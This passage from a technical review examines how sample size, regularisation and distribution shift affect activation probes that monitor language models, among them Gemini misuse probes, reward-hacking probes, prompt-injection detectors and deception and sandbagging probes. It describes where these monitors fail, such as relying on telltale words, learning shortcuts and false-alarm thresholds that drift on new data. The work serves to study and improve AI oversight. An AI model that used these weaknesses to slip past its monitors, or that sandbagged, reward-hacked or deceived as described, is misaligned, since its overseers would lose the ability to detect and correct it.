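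| Dataset | Examples per intent | Covariance points | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 5 | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 10 | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
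| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Shrinkage helped a great deal with 15 data points and very little with 750 or more. Talur and colleagues saw the same trend within CLINC150 when they varied the number of intents, so differences between datasets cannot fully explain it.

The choice of correction mattered much less than using one at all. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage scored within about 0.001 of fixed-strength shrinkage in every row. The diagonal estimate was also close, so with this little data the detector gained almost nothing from the covariances between entries.

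### Why performance did not collapse near n = d

In a separate test on ROSTD, AUROC rose sharply until about 400 points were used to estimate the covariance, and only modestly after that. The early rise fits the theory, which predicts that when Σ = I, a pseudo-inverse detector does best at n = d/2, or 384 here. But the theory predicts that performance will collapse as n approaches d = 768, and Talur and colleagues did not report a collapse.

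The CLINC150 results conflict with the theory more clearly. The theory predicts that a pseudo-inverse detector with 750 points keeps only about 15% of the ideal signal. If the true covariance matrix could do no better than shrinkage, which had an AUROC of 0.948, the pseudo-inverse detector should score about 0.60, but its measured AUROC was 0.943.

A likely reason is that the features have few directions with substantial variance, and the software discarded many of the others. Fine-tuning concentrates variance in the directions that distinguish the intents. Pseudo-inverse routines usually treat eigenvalues below a tiny fraction of the largest as zero. The paper's covariance formula raises this cutoff because it subtracts the mean of all points instead of each intent's own mean, so differences between intents add to the largest eigenvalues.

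If only 100 directions remained above the cutoff, the √(1 − γ) rule would imply that 400 points keep 87% of the signal and 750 points keep 93%. This would explain both the levelling off on ROSTD and the small effect of shrinkage on CLINC150. The explanation requires the cutoff as well as a low effective dimension, because an exact inverse gives low-variance directions their full weight. Checking it would require the eigenvalues of the features and the software's cutoff.

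Such a cutoff is unreliable because it often depends on numerical precision. Running the same code at higher precision could bring the collapse back.

### Harmful prompts in larger language models

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares covariance estimators on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its monitor, HERALD, computes a discriminant direction for harmful prompts at every layer and projects the last token's activation onto it. HERALD summarises in seven numbers how the projection changes from layer to layer, and a small neural network uses those numbers to classify the prompt.

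The scores are F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column shows the scores with only 100 training examples.

| Method for the directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
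| Inverse of S, no shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal estimate | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| Difference of means | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not given |
| Random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | not given |

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments, the fixed ridge scored 2.1 points higher than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage at 100 examples, which contradicts their claim that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce. With all the training data, Ledoit–Wolf led the ridge by 0.3–0.4 points, less than the 0.5 points they treat as statistically significant.

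The scores for the unregularised inverse are suspiciously low. The paper also includes results for 10,000 training examples, so the full training set was probably larger, which would make γ at most 0.41. Discriminant analysis should then keep at least 77% of the class separation, but it scored about 16 points below random directions.

Overfitting could explain part of this. HERALD computes its directions and trains its neural network on the same prompts. An overfitted direction separates those prompts much better than new ones, so the network is trained on a wider separation than new prompts have. This effect would be severe with 100 examples but should be moderate with more than 10,000. For the full dataset, a numerical problem, such as inverting the matrix at low precision, seems more likely.

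Random directions scored 77 or more, so most of HERALD's performance does not depend on finding the right direction. This makes the estimators look more alike than they would in a monitor that uses a single weighted sum.

HERALD's directions also look more reproducible than they probably are. Directions from five random 80% samples of the training data had average cosines of 0.972–0.994, but those samples overlap. If the formula for a difference of means holds here, non-overlapping samples of the same size would give cosines of about 0.86–0.97.

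### Why a fixed ridge can beat Ledoit–Wolf

*Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) points out that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does not directly optimise classification, so a ridge that happens to suit the classes can do better.

The ridge of 0.01 may have been a lucky choice for Llama. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 at the layer they used in Llama-3.1-8B. If HERALD's activations had a similar scale, the fixed ridge would be about equal to the average variance. For 100 examples and an effective dimension of 20, the Ledoit–Wolf formula gives a ridge of only about a fifth of the average variance.

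The same ridge would have almost no effect in Gemma-3-12B, where the average variance was 4,000–7,000. Sadeghi and Becker therefore expressed every ridge as a multiple of the average variance.

They also showed that the best amount of shrinkage depends on whether the direction is used for detection or steering. They varied the ridge from weak to very strong, where the direction becomes the difference of means. At each setting, they measured how well the direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how strongly it steered the model. To compare steering fairly, they scaled each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

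In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best ridge for steering was at least as strong as the best ridge for detection. For sentiment, an intermediate ridge steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched. A developer who tunes a ridge for detection therefore needs to tune it again for steering.

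### Tuned and fixed penalties in logistic probes

Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with the same logistic probe at a fixed penalty. They used six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, for 36 combinations. For each layer, RAPTOR tries 100 penalties and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. The fixed penalty was 1 divided by the number of training examples, which is near the weak end of RAPTOR's range.

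Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all layers, and by 3.1 points at the layer with the best validation accuracy. The table shows the best-layer gains for each dataset, averaged over the six models. Its last column compares RAPTOR with a plain difference of means.

| Dataset | Gain over fixed penalty | Gain over difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| True and false common claims | 6.3 | 3.5 |
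| Hate speech | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| True and false facts (CounterFact) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Movie-review sentiment | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| True and false statements about cities | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Tuning helped most on the two datasets with the lowest accuracy, hate speech and common claims. A weak penalty lets the probe fit nearly every training label, including those that the activations do not predict. On statements about cities, nearly every probe was over 98% accurate at its best layer, so tuning could improve accuracy only slightly.

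On common claims, the probe with the fixed penalty was 2.8 points less accurate than the difference of means. A logistic probe with the wrong penalty can therefore do worse than a method that ignores covariance. RAPTOR first rescales every entry to have the same variance, while the difference of means uses the raw activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covariance.

How researchers split the data can also affect which method appears more accurate. On CounterFact, RAPTOR was 1.9 points more accurate than xRFM, the nonlinear method, when Gao and colleagues split the data by row, but only 0.01 points more accurate when they kept all statements about a subject together. They did not repeat this test for the fixed penalty.

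### Few-shot classification with embeddings

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tested shrinkage on embeddings, which are activations that represent a whole text. Using three embedding models and four text-classification datasets with 4 to 150 classes each, Qu compared discriminant analysis with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage against a tuned linear probe and a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

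On E5-Mistral, which is based on a 7-billion-parameter language model and has 4,096 dimensions, discriminant analysis with shrinkage beat both alternatives in all 16 settings, though its advantage decreased with more examples per class. On the two smaller models, related methods that also regularise the within-class covariance generally did not beat the simple alternatives.

Using tests specified in advance, Qu attributed the difference to the embedding model, not its number of dimensions. This fits the theory, in which how much adjusting for covariance helps depends on how the class differences line up with the variance. But E5-Mistral was the only model of its type in the study, so the result may not extend to other large language models.

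### Image defects and low-variance directions

Image researchers had compared similar estimators several years earlier. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in images of 15 kinds of products and surfaces, such as bottles, screws and carpets. They fitted their detector to an image classifier's activations, using only images without defects.

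At the best layer of one network, the AUROC was 0.829 for ordinary distance from the mean, 0.851 with a diagonal covariance estimate, and 0.967 with a full covariance matrix and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The comparison did not include a full matrix without shrinkage, so the results show that using covariances raised the AUROC but not how much of the gain required shrinkage.

The low-variance directions contained most of the signal. The AUROC fell to 0.934 when Rippel and colleagues kept only the leading directions, which hold 99% of the variance, but was 0.961 when they kept only the directions that hold the last 1%.

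*ReMaD* (2026) addresses the opposite concern, that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies noisy features. Its reduced-rank inverse discards those features, so the method would miss anomalies that appear only along the discarded directions.

Shrinkage did not make Rippel and colleagues' thresholds reliable. For one network, a chi-square threshold meant to flag 0.3% of defect-free images flagged 99.8% of them. Adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones, reduced the rate to 13.5%, still 45 times the target. For a larger network, the rate was 44.7% even with the altered copies.

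### Which estimator wins, and against which baseline

Across these studies, some regularisation nearly always worked better than none when examples were scarce, but no estimator was best everywhere. A fixed regularisation strength and Ledoit–Wolf performed almost equally well in Talur and colleagues' experiments, while a fixed ridge performed best at 100 examples in HERALD. For logistic probes, a tuned penalty was the safest choice, but tuning requires labelled validation data.

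Estimating the covariances between entries made a large difference for image defects and in Sadeghi and Becker's probes, but not for chatbot requests or HERALD. The chatbot detectors mostly had fewer than 100 points, too few to estimate covariances well, and fine-tuning had already made the intents easier to separate. In HERALD, the neural network could partly make up for imperfect directions.

Comparing shrinkage only with an unregularised baseline can make its benefit look far larger than it is. In HERALD, Ledoit–Wolf gained 25–27 points over the unregularised inverse but only 0.5–0.8 over the difference of means. In Talur and colleagues' tests with five examples per intent, shrinkage raised the AUROC by up to 0.24 over the pseudo-inverse, but by at most 0.005 over the diagonal estimate and at most 0.015 over a score based only on the classifier's outputs.

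A broken baseline can also make a whole family of methods look worse than it is. The first version of Qu's study tested seven variants of discriminant analysis, several of which used a pseudo-inverse. With equal numbers of examples per class, the pseudo-inverse removed all the information about differences between the classes. The results were then so arbitrary that changing the number of processor threads changed the accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by 57 for one variant. Discriminant analysis with a tuned ridge instead of the pseudo-inverse beat the best original variant in 45 of 48 settings, and Qu withdrew the earlier advice on which variant to use.

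## Monitors built for use: their sample sizes and their failures on new data

A monitor in use receives inputs that its training data did not cover, and more training examples of the same kind may not prepare it for them. Two monitors from 2026 illustrate the problem. Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results from Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google has since deployed for Gemini's users. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* describes probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

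### What the developers report

The table covers the Gemini probe the team selected for further tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives no sample sizes, threshold or error rates in its summary of findings.

| | Gemini misuse probe | Goodfire reward-hacking probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension d | not reported | not in summary |
| Training examples | 3,175 prompts | synthetic code examples, number not in summary |
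| γ = d/n | unknown without d | unknown without d and n |
| Ordinary test examples | 33,132 short prompts, 812 long ones | not in summary |
| Harmful test examples | 431 short prompts, 259 conversations, 231 long prompts | not in summary |
| Threshold | lowest weighted error on validation data | not in summary |
| False positive rate | 0.7% on short prompts, 1.2% on long ones | not in summary |
| Missed attacks | 8.6% of short prompts, 26% of conversations, 3.0% of long prompts | not in summary |
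| Tightest false positive limit the test could support | 0.009% for short prompts, 0.37% for long ones | unknown |

The counts of harmful examples are derived from the published error percentages. For example, 3.03% and 87.88% are 7 and 203 out of 231. Some of these counts do not match the dataset sizes listed in the paper.

If Gemini's activations had 4,096 entries, γ would be about 1.3. That would understate how much the probe has to fit, because its first layer, which turns each activation into 100 numbers, would have 409,600 weights.

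The last row applies the rule of three to a test with no false alarms. The probe's actual rate of 0.7% on short prompts would mean about 7,000 alarms per million ordinary requests, so the size of that test set was not the main limitation. The test was much weaker for harmless cybersecurity questions because it had only 149 single prompts and 61 conversations. The probe flagged 7 of the 61 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 22%.

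The weighted error counts a false positive on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues first used a factor of fifty but lowered it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weights, the selected probe flagged only 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks.

Goodfire found its direction by taking the difference of means between simple synthetic code examples. A direction found this way can be stable with few examples but still reflect the style of the synthetic code. To show that the direction represents cheating, Goodfire lists internet texts that activate it strongly, including a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. That passage only describes cheating, so a monitor based on this direction might also flag harmless discussions of it.

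Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses. It also found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. At those rates, a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. Measuring false alarms requires a large set of honest runs.

### Long prompts, training variety and random seeds

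The Gemini team trained most of its probes on prompts under 10,000 tokens and then tested them on much longer ones. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
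| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

A linear probe that averages over tokens dilutes the signal in a long prompt. A 1,000-token attack is about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but the rest can still outweigh them. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of its heads (separate scoring rules). This prevents dilution, but any of nearly a million ordinary tokens could produce the highest score. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window. More short training prompts would not have given the linear probe examples of averaging over a long one.

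The two attention probes give the clearest evidence about the effect of training variety because they share an architecture. Adding long prompts to the training data cut missed long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3% and the weighted test error from 3.5% to 2.4%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Long prompts also required smaller training batches, so training variety was not the only difference between the probes.

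Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The training set for their selected probe included only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and the probe still missed 26% of such attacks in the test. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The choice among 100 random starting points, or seeds, mattered less than the choice of architecture. Picking the seed that did best on validation data lowered the weighted test error, compared with the median seed, by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3 points across architectures. Switching from the linear probe to the selected architecture lowered the median seed's error from 6.4% to 2.7%.

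The seed chosen for the attention probe had a test error of 3.5%, while the best seed had 1.8%. For one linear probe, choosing the seed by validation error gave a slightly worse result than the median seed. None of the ordinary examples in the validation set were coding prompts, but all the short ordinary prompts in the test set were, so more validation prompts of the same kind might not have led to better choices.

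### The part of the error that does not fall with n

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on one source of data and uses it on another. Let w be its fitted weights, w∞ the weights it would reach with unlimited data from the training source, and w* the ideal weights for the new source. The error in the score of an input x is

score error = (w − w∞)·x + (w∞ − w*)·x

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second part comes from distribution shift, a difference between the two sources, and does not depend on n. If w equals w∞ on average, the expected squared error has the form A/n + B.

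For example, a mean-difference probe is trained on n examples with d = 4,096, Σ = I and equal classes. In the training source, the class means differ by 2 in one entry, which carries the real signal, and by 3 in another, which carries a shortcut such as a phrase in the prompt template. In the new source, only the real signal remains. The expected squared error is about 4d/n + 9, where the 9 comes from the shortcut and doesn't shrink as n grows. The error is about 11 with 8,192 examples and about 9.4 with five times as many.

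| Training examples | AUROC on training source | AUROC on new source | AUROC on new source without the shortcut entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 8,192 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 40,960 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Held-out examples from the training source would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. With 8,192 examples, removing the shortcut entry improves the probe more than unlimited data would.

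In real learning curves, Checkervarty separated the AUROC that a curve approaches from the number of examples needed for half of the total gain. When the training data were real conversations of the same kind as the test data, the curves approached 0.99–1.00. With synthetic conversations written to imitate that kind, they approached only 0.84–0.96. Half of the gain took a median of 7–17 examples with either type of data, so the benefit of adding synthetic examples ran out early.

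Better synthetic data raised the final level by up to 0.23 when a language model wrote the generation prompts from samples of the target conversations. The number of examples needed for half the gain hardly changed. Adding more of the same data sometimes lowered performance. One probe, which checks whether a reply follows the user's instructions, was trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a general description. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 conversations to 0.71 with 590, perhaps because it learned the peculiarities of the synthetic conversations more precisely.

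Shift also changes the false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose ordinary scores are Gaussian and a developer sets a threshold for 5% false positives. If ordinary inputs in use score half a standard deviation higher, the monitor flags 13% of them. At a full standard deviation higher, it flags 26%. The rates of 12–20% that Tehabsim and colleagues measured on real users' prompts would correspond to a rise of about 0.5–0.8 standard deviations.

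*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a monitor's alarm threshold would work on new tasks. The monitor predicted whether an AI agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in the text it was reading. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the task. Gao used 100 tasks to choose a threshold that should keep the false alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. On new tasks, 14 out of 75 had false alarms, a rate of 18.7%. If the old and new tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.17%.

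The threshold also has to be stricter when false alarms are counted by task rather than by attempt. If a monitor flags 5% of safe attempts and the attempts are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of safe tasks with ten attempts. A developer who counts each attempt as a separate example would miss this, however many attempts the test includes.

### When the text gives the answer away

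A probe for any behaviour can respond to words that mention that behaviour, in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning, just as a lie detector can learn to recognise an instruction to lie.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

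The drop could have two causes. The probe may have learned to rely on the telltale text although the activations contained other evidence, which would be a shift problem. Or the activations may have contained little other evidence, in which case no linear probe at that layer could do well. A developer can distinguish the two by training a new probe on filtered data. If it succeeds, the old probe had learned the wrong direction. Either way, more training examples with the telltale text would mainly make a probe better at detecting that text.

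*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing highly predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below chance. Given one malicious and one benign request, the probes now scored the benign one higher more than 90% of the time, so the remaining text still distinguished the classes, but in the opposite direction from the one the probes had learned.

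### Do regularisation and fewer dimensions help under shift?

In the worked example, the usual remedies for small samples, which simplify the probe, do not reliably improve its performance on new data. A ridge penalty would not help at all because, with Σ = I, it shrinks the weights on the signal and the shortcut by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Dropping one of the two informative entries can help or hurt, depending on which one the developer keeps. With unlimited data, the AUROC on the new source is 0.92 if the developer keeps the signal and 0.5 if the developer keeps the shortcut.

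Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, compared regularisation with better training data. Their probes detect instructions that attackers hide in emails, files and other text an AI agent reads. In the standard training data, the harmless examples come from other moments of attacked conversations, so attacks tend to come at different points in a conversation than the harmless examples and to follow longer texts. Seven numbers describing position and length were enough for an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the standard test, without any access to the model.

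Kale and Vishwanath ran a harder test with "clean twins" (the same moments in conversations without the attack) and "look-alikes" (harmless notices in the attack's formatting). They then added similar examples to the training data. The table shows medians over six language models. The first two result columns use the default threshold, and the last two use a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary text in the training applications.

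| Probe | Clean twins flagged, familiar / new applications | Look-alikes flagged, familiar / new | Successful attacks caught, familiar | Successful attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe and data | 80% / 70% | 98% / 94% | 79% | 80% |
| Regularised probe, standard data | 59% / 39% | 95% / 81% | 91% | 69% |
| Regularised probe, matched negatives added | 17% / 6% | 11% / 10% | 95% | 82% |

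The regularised probe was clearly better in familiar applications and accounted for most of the increase in attacks caught. In new applications it flagged fewer clean twins but also caught fewer attacks. It still flagged nearly all look-alikes in familiar applications, so it did not solve the formatting problem. The two probes also differed in their fitting procedure and class weights, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference.

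Another comparison varied the kind of examples added but not their number. Adding clean twins to the standard data reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding clean moments from other points in conversations reduced it only to 45%. The standard data for familiar applications already had about 17,000 to 24,000 rows, so γ would be at most 0.24 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Many rows come from the same tasks, so the effective sample is smaller, but the twins helped because they broke the link between position and label.

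In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) argue that a probe's transfer to new data depends on which subspace of the activations it uses. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (d = 4,096) with 231 role-play examples, so γ was about 18, and tested them on three other datasets. The full probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on one dataset, in which the model denies insider trading. The table shows the other two, which were harder.

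| Directions available to the probe | Reports about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All the chosen directions came from the 100 directions of greatest variance in the role-play data. To choose 19 of them without using the new datasets, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judged how well that direction would generalise. The probe's weights were always learned from the role-play examples.

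Reducing the number of dimensions was not enough by itself. On both harder datasets, keeping the highest-variance directions did far worse than using labels to choose the same number of directions. Keeping the directions with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same results as using all 4,096.

With γ near 18, sampling error must have been large, but it can't explain the whole gap. Probes trained on about 200 examples from the insider-trading reports, using the same 100 directions, had an AUROC above 0.93 on held-out reports. The 231 role-play examples were therefore less useful mainly because they came from a different source than the reports.

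A weakness of the subspace account is that the directions chosen for the three datasets hardly overlap. The lists share five directions in total, and random lists of the same lengths would share about four. Each new dataset may therefore need its own subspace, and a developer without labels from that dataset can only guess which one. The language model's guesses closed 78% of the gap to the label-based choice for the insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging.

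### Can records from real monitors give a required sample size?

In the Gemini results, a probe trained on about 3,000 prompts had a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts from a different source. The main comparison uses a single training mixture, so the results do not show how well the probe would have performed with 300 or 30,000 prompts.

Comparing monitors from different teams would not fill this gap. Google's and Goodfire's probes differ in the behaviour they detect, the language model they monitor, their architecture and the quality of their data, and any of these could be the reason if the probe with more examples did better. Teams that collect more data also tend to collect more kinds of data, so even a consistent link between sample size and accuracy could be due to variety.

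A developer can learn more by training one architecture on a quarter, half and all of the data, keeping the mix of sources fixed. The developer then needs to test each version on held-out examples from the training sources and on a source the probe has never seen. If performance on both tests is still rising as data is added, more of the same data should help. If performance has levelled off only on the new source, the developer needs different data. A few dozen examples from that source may be enough to make a difference, as 32 were when McKenzie and colleagues adapted their probe.
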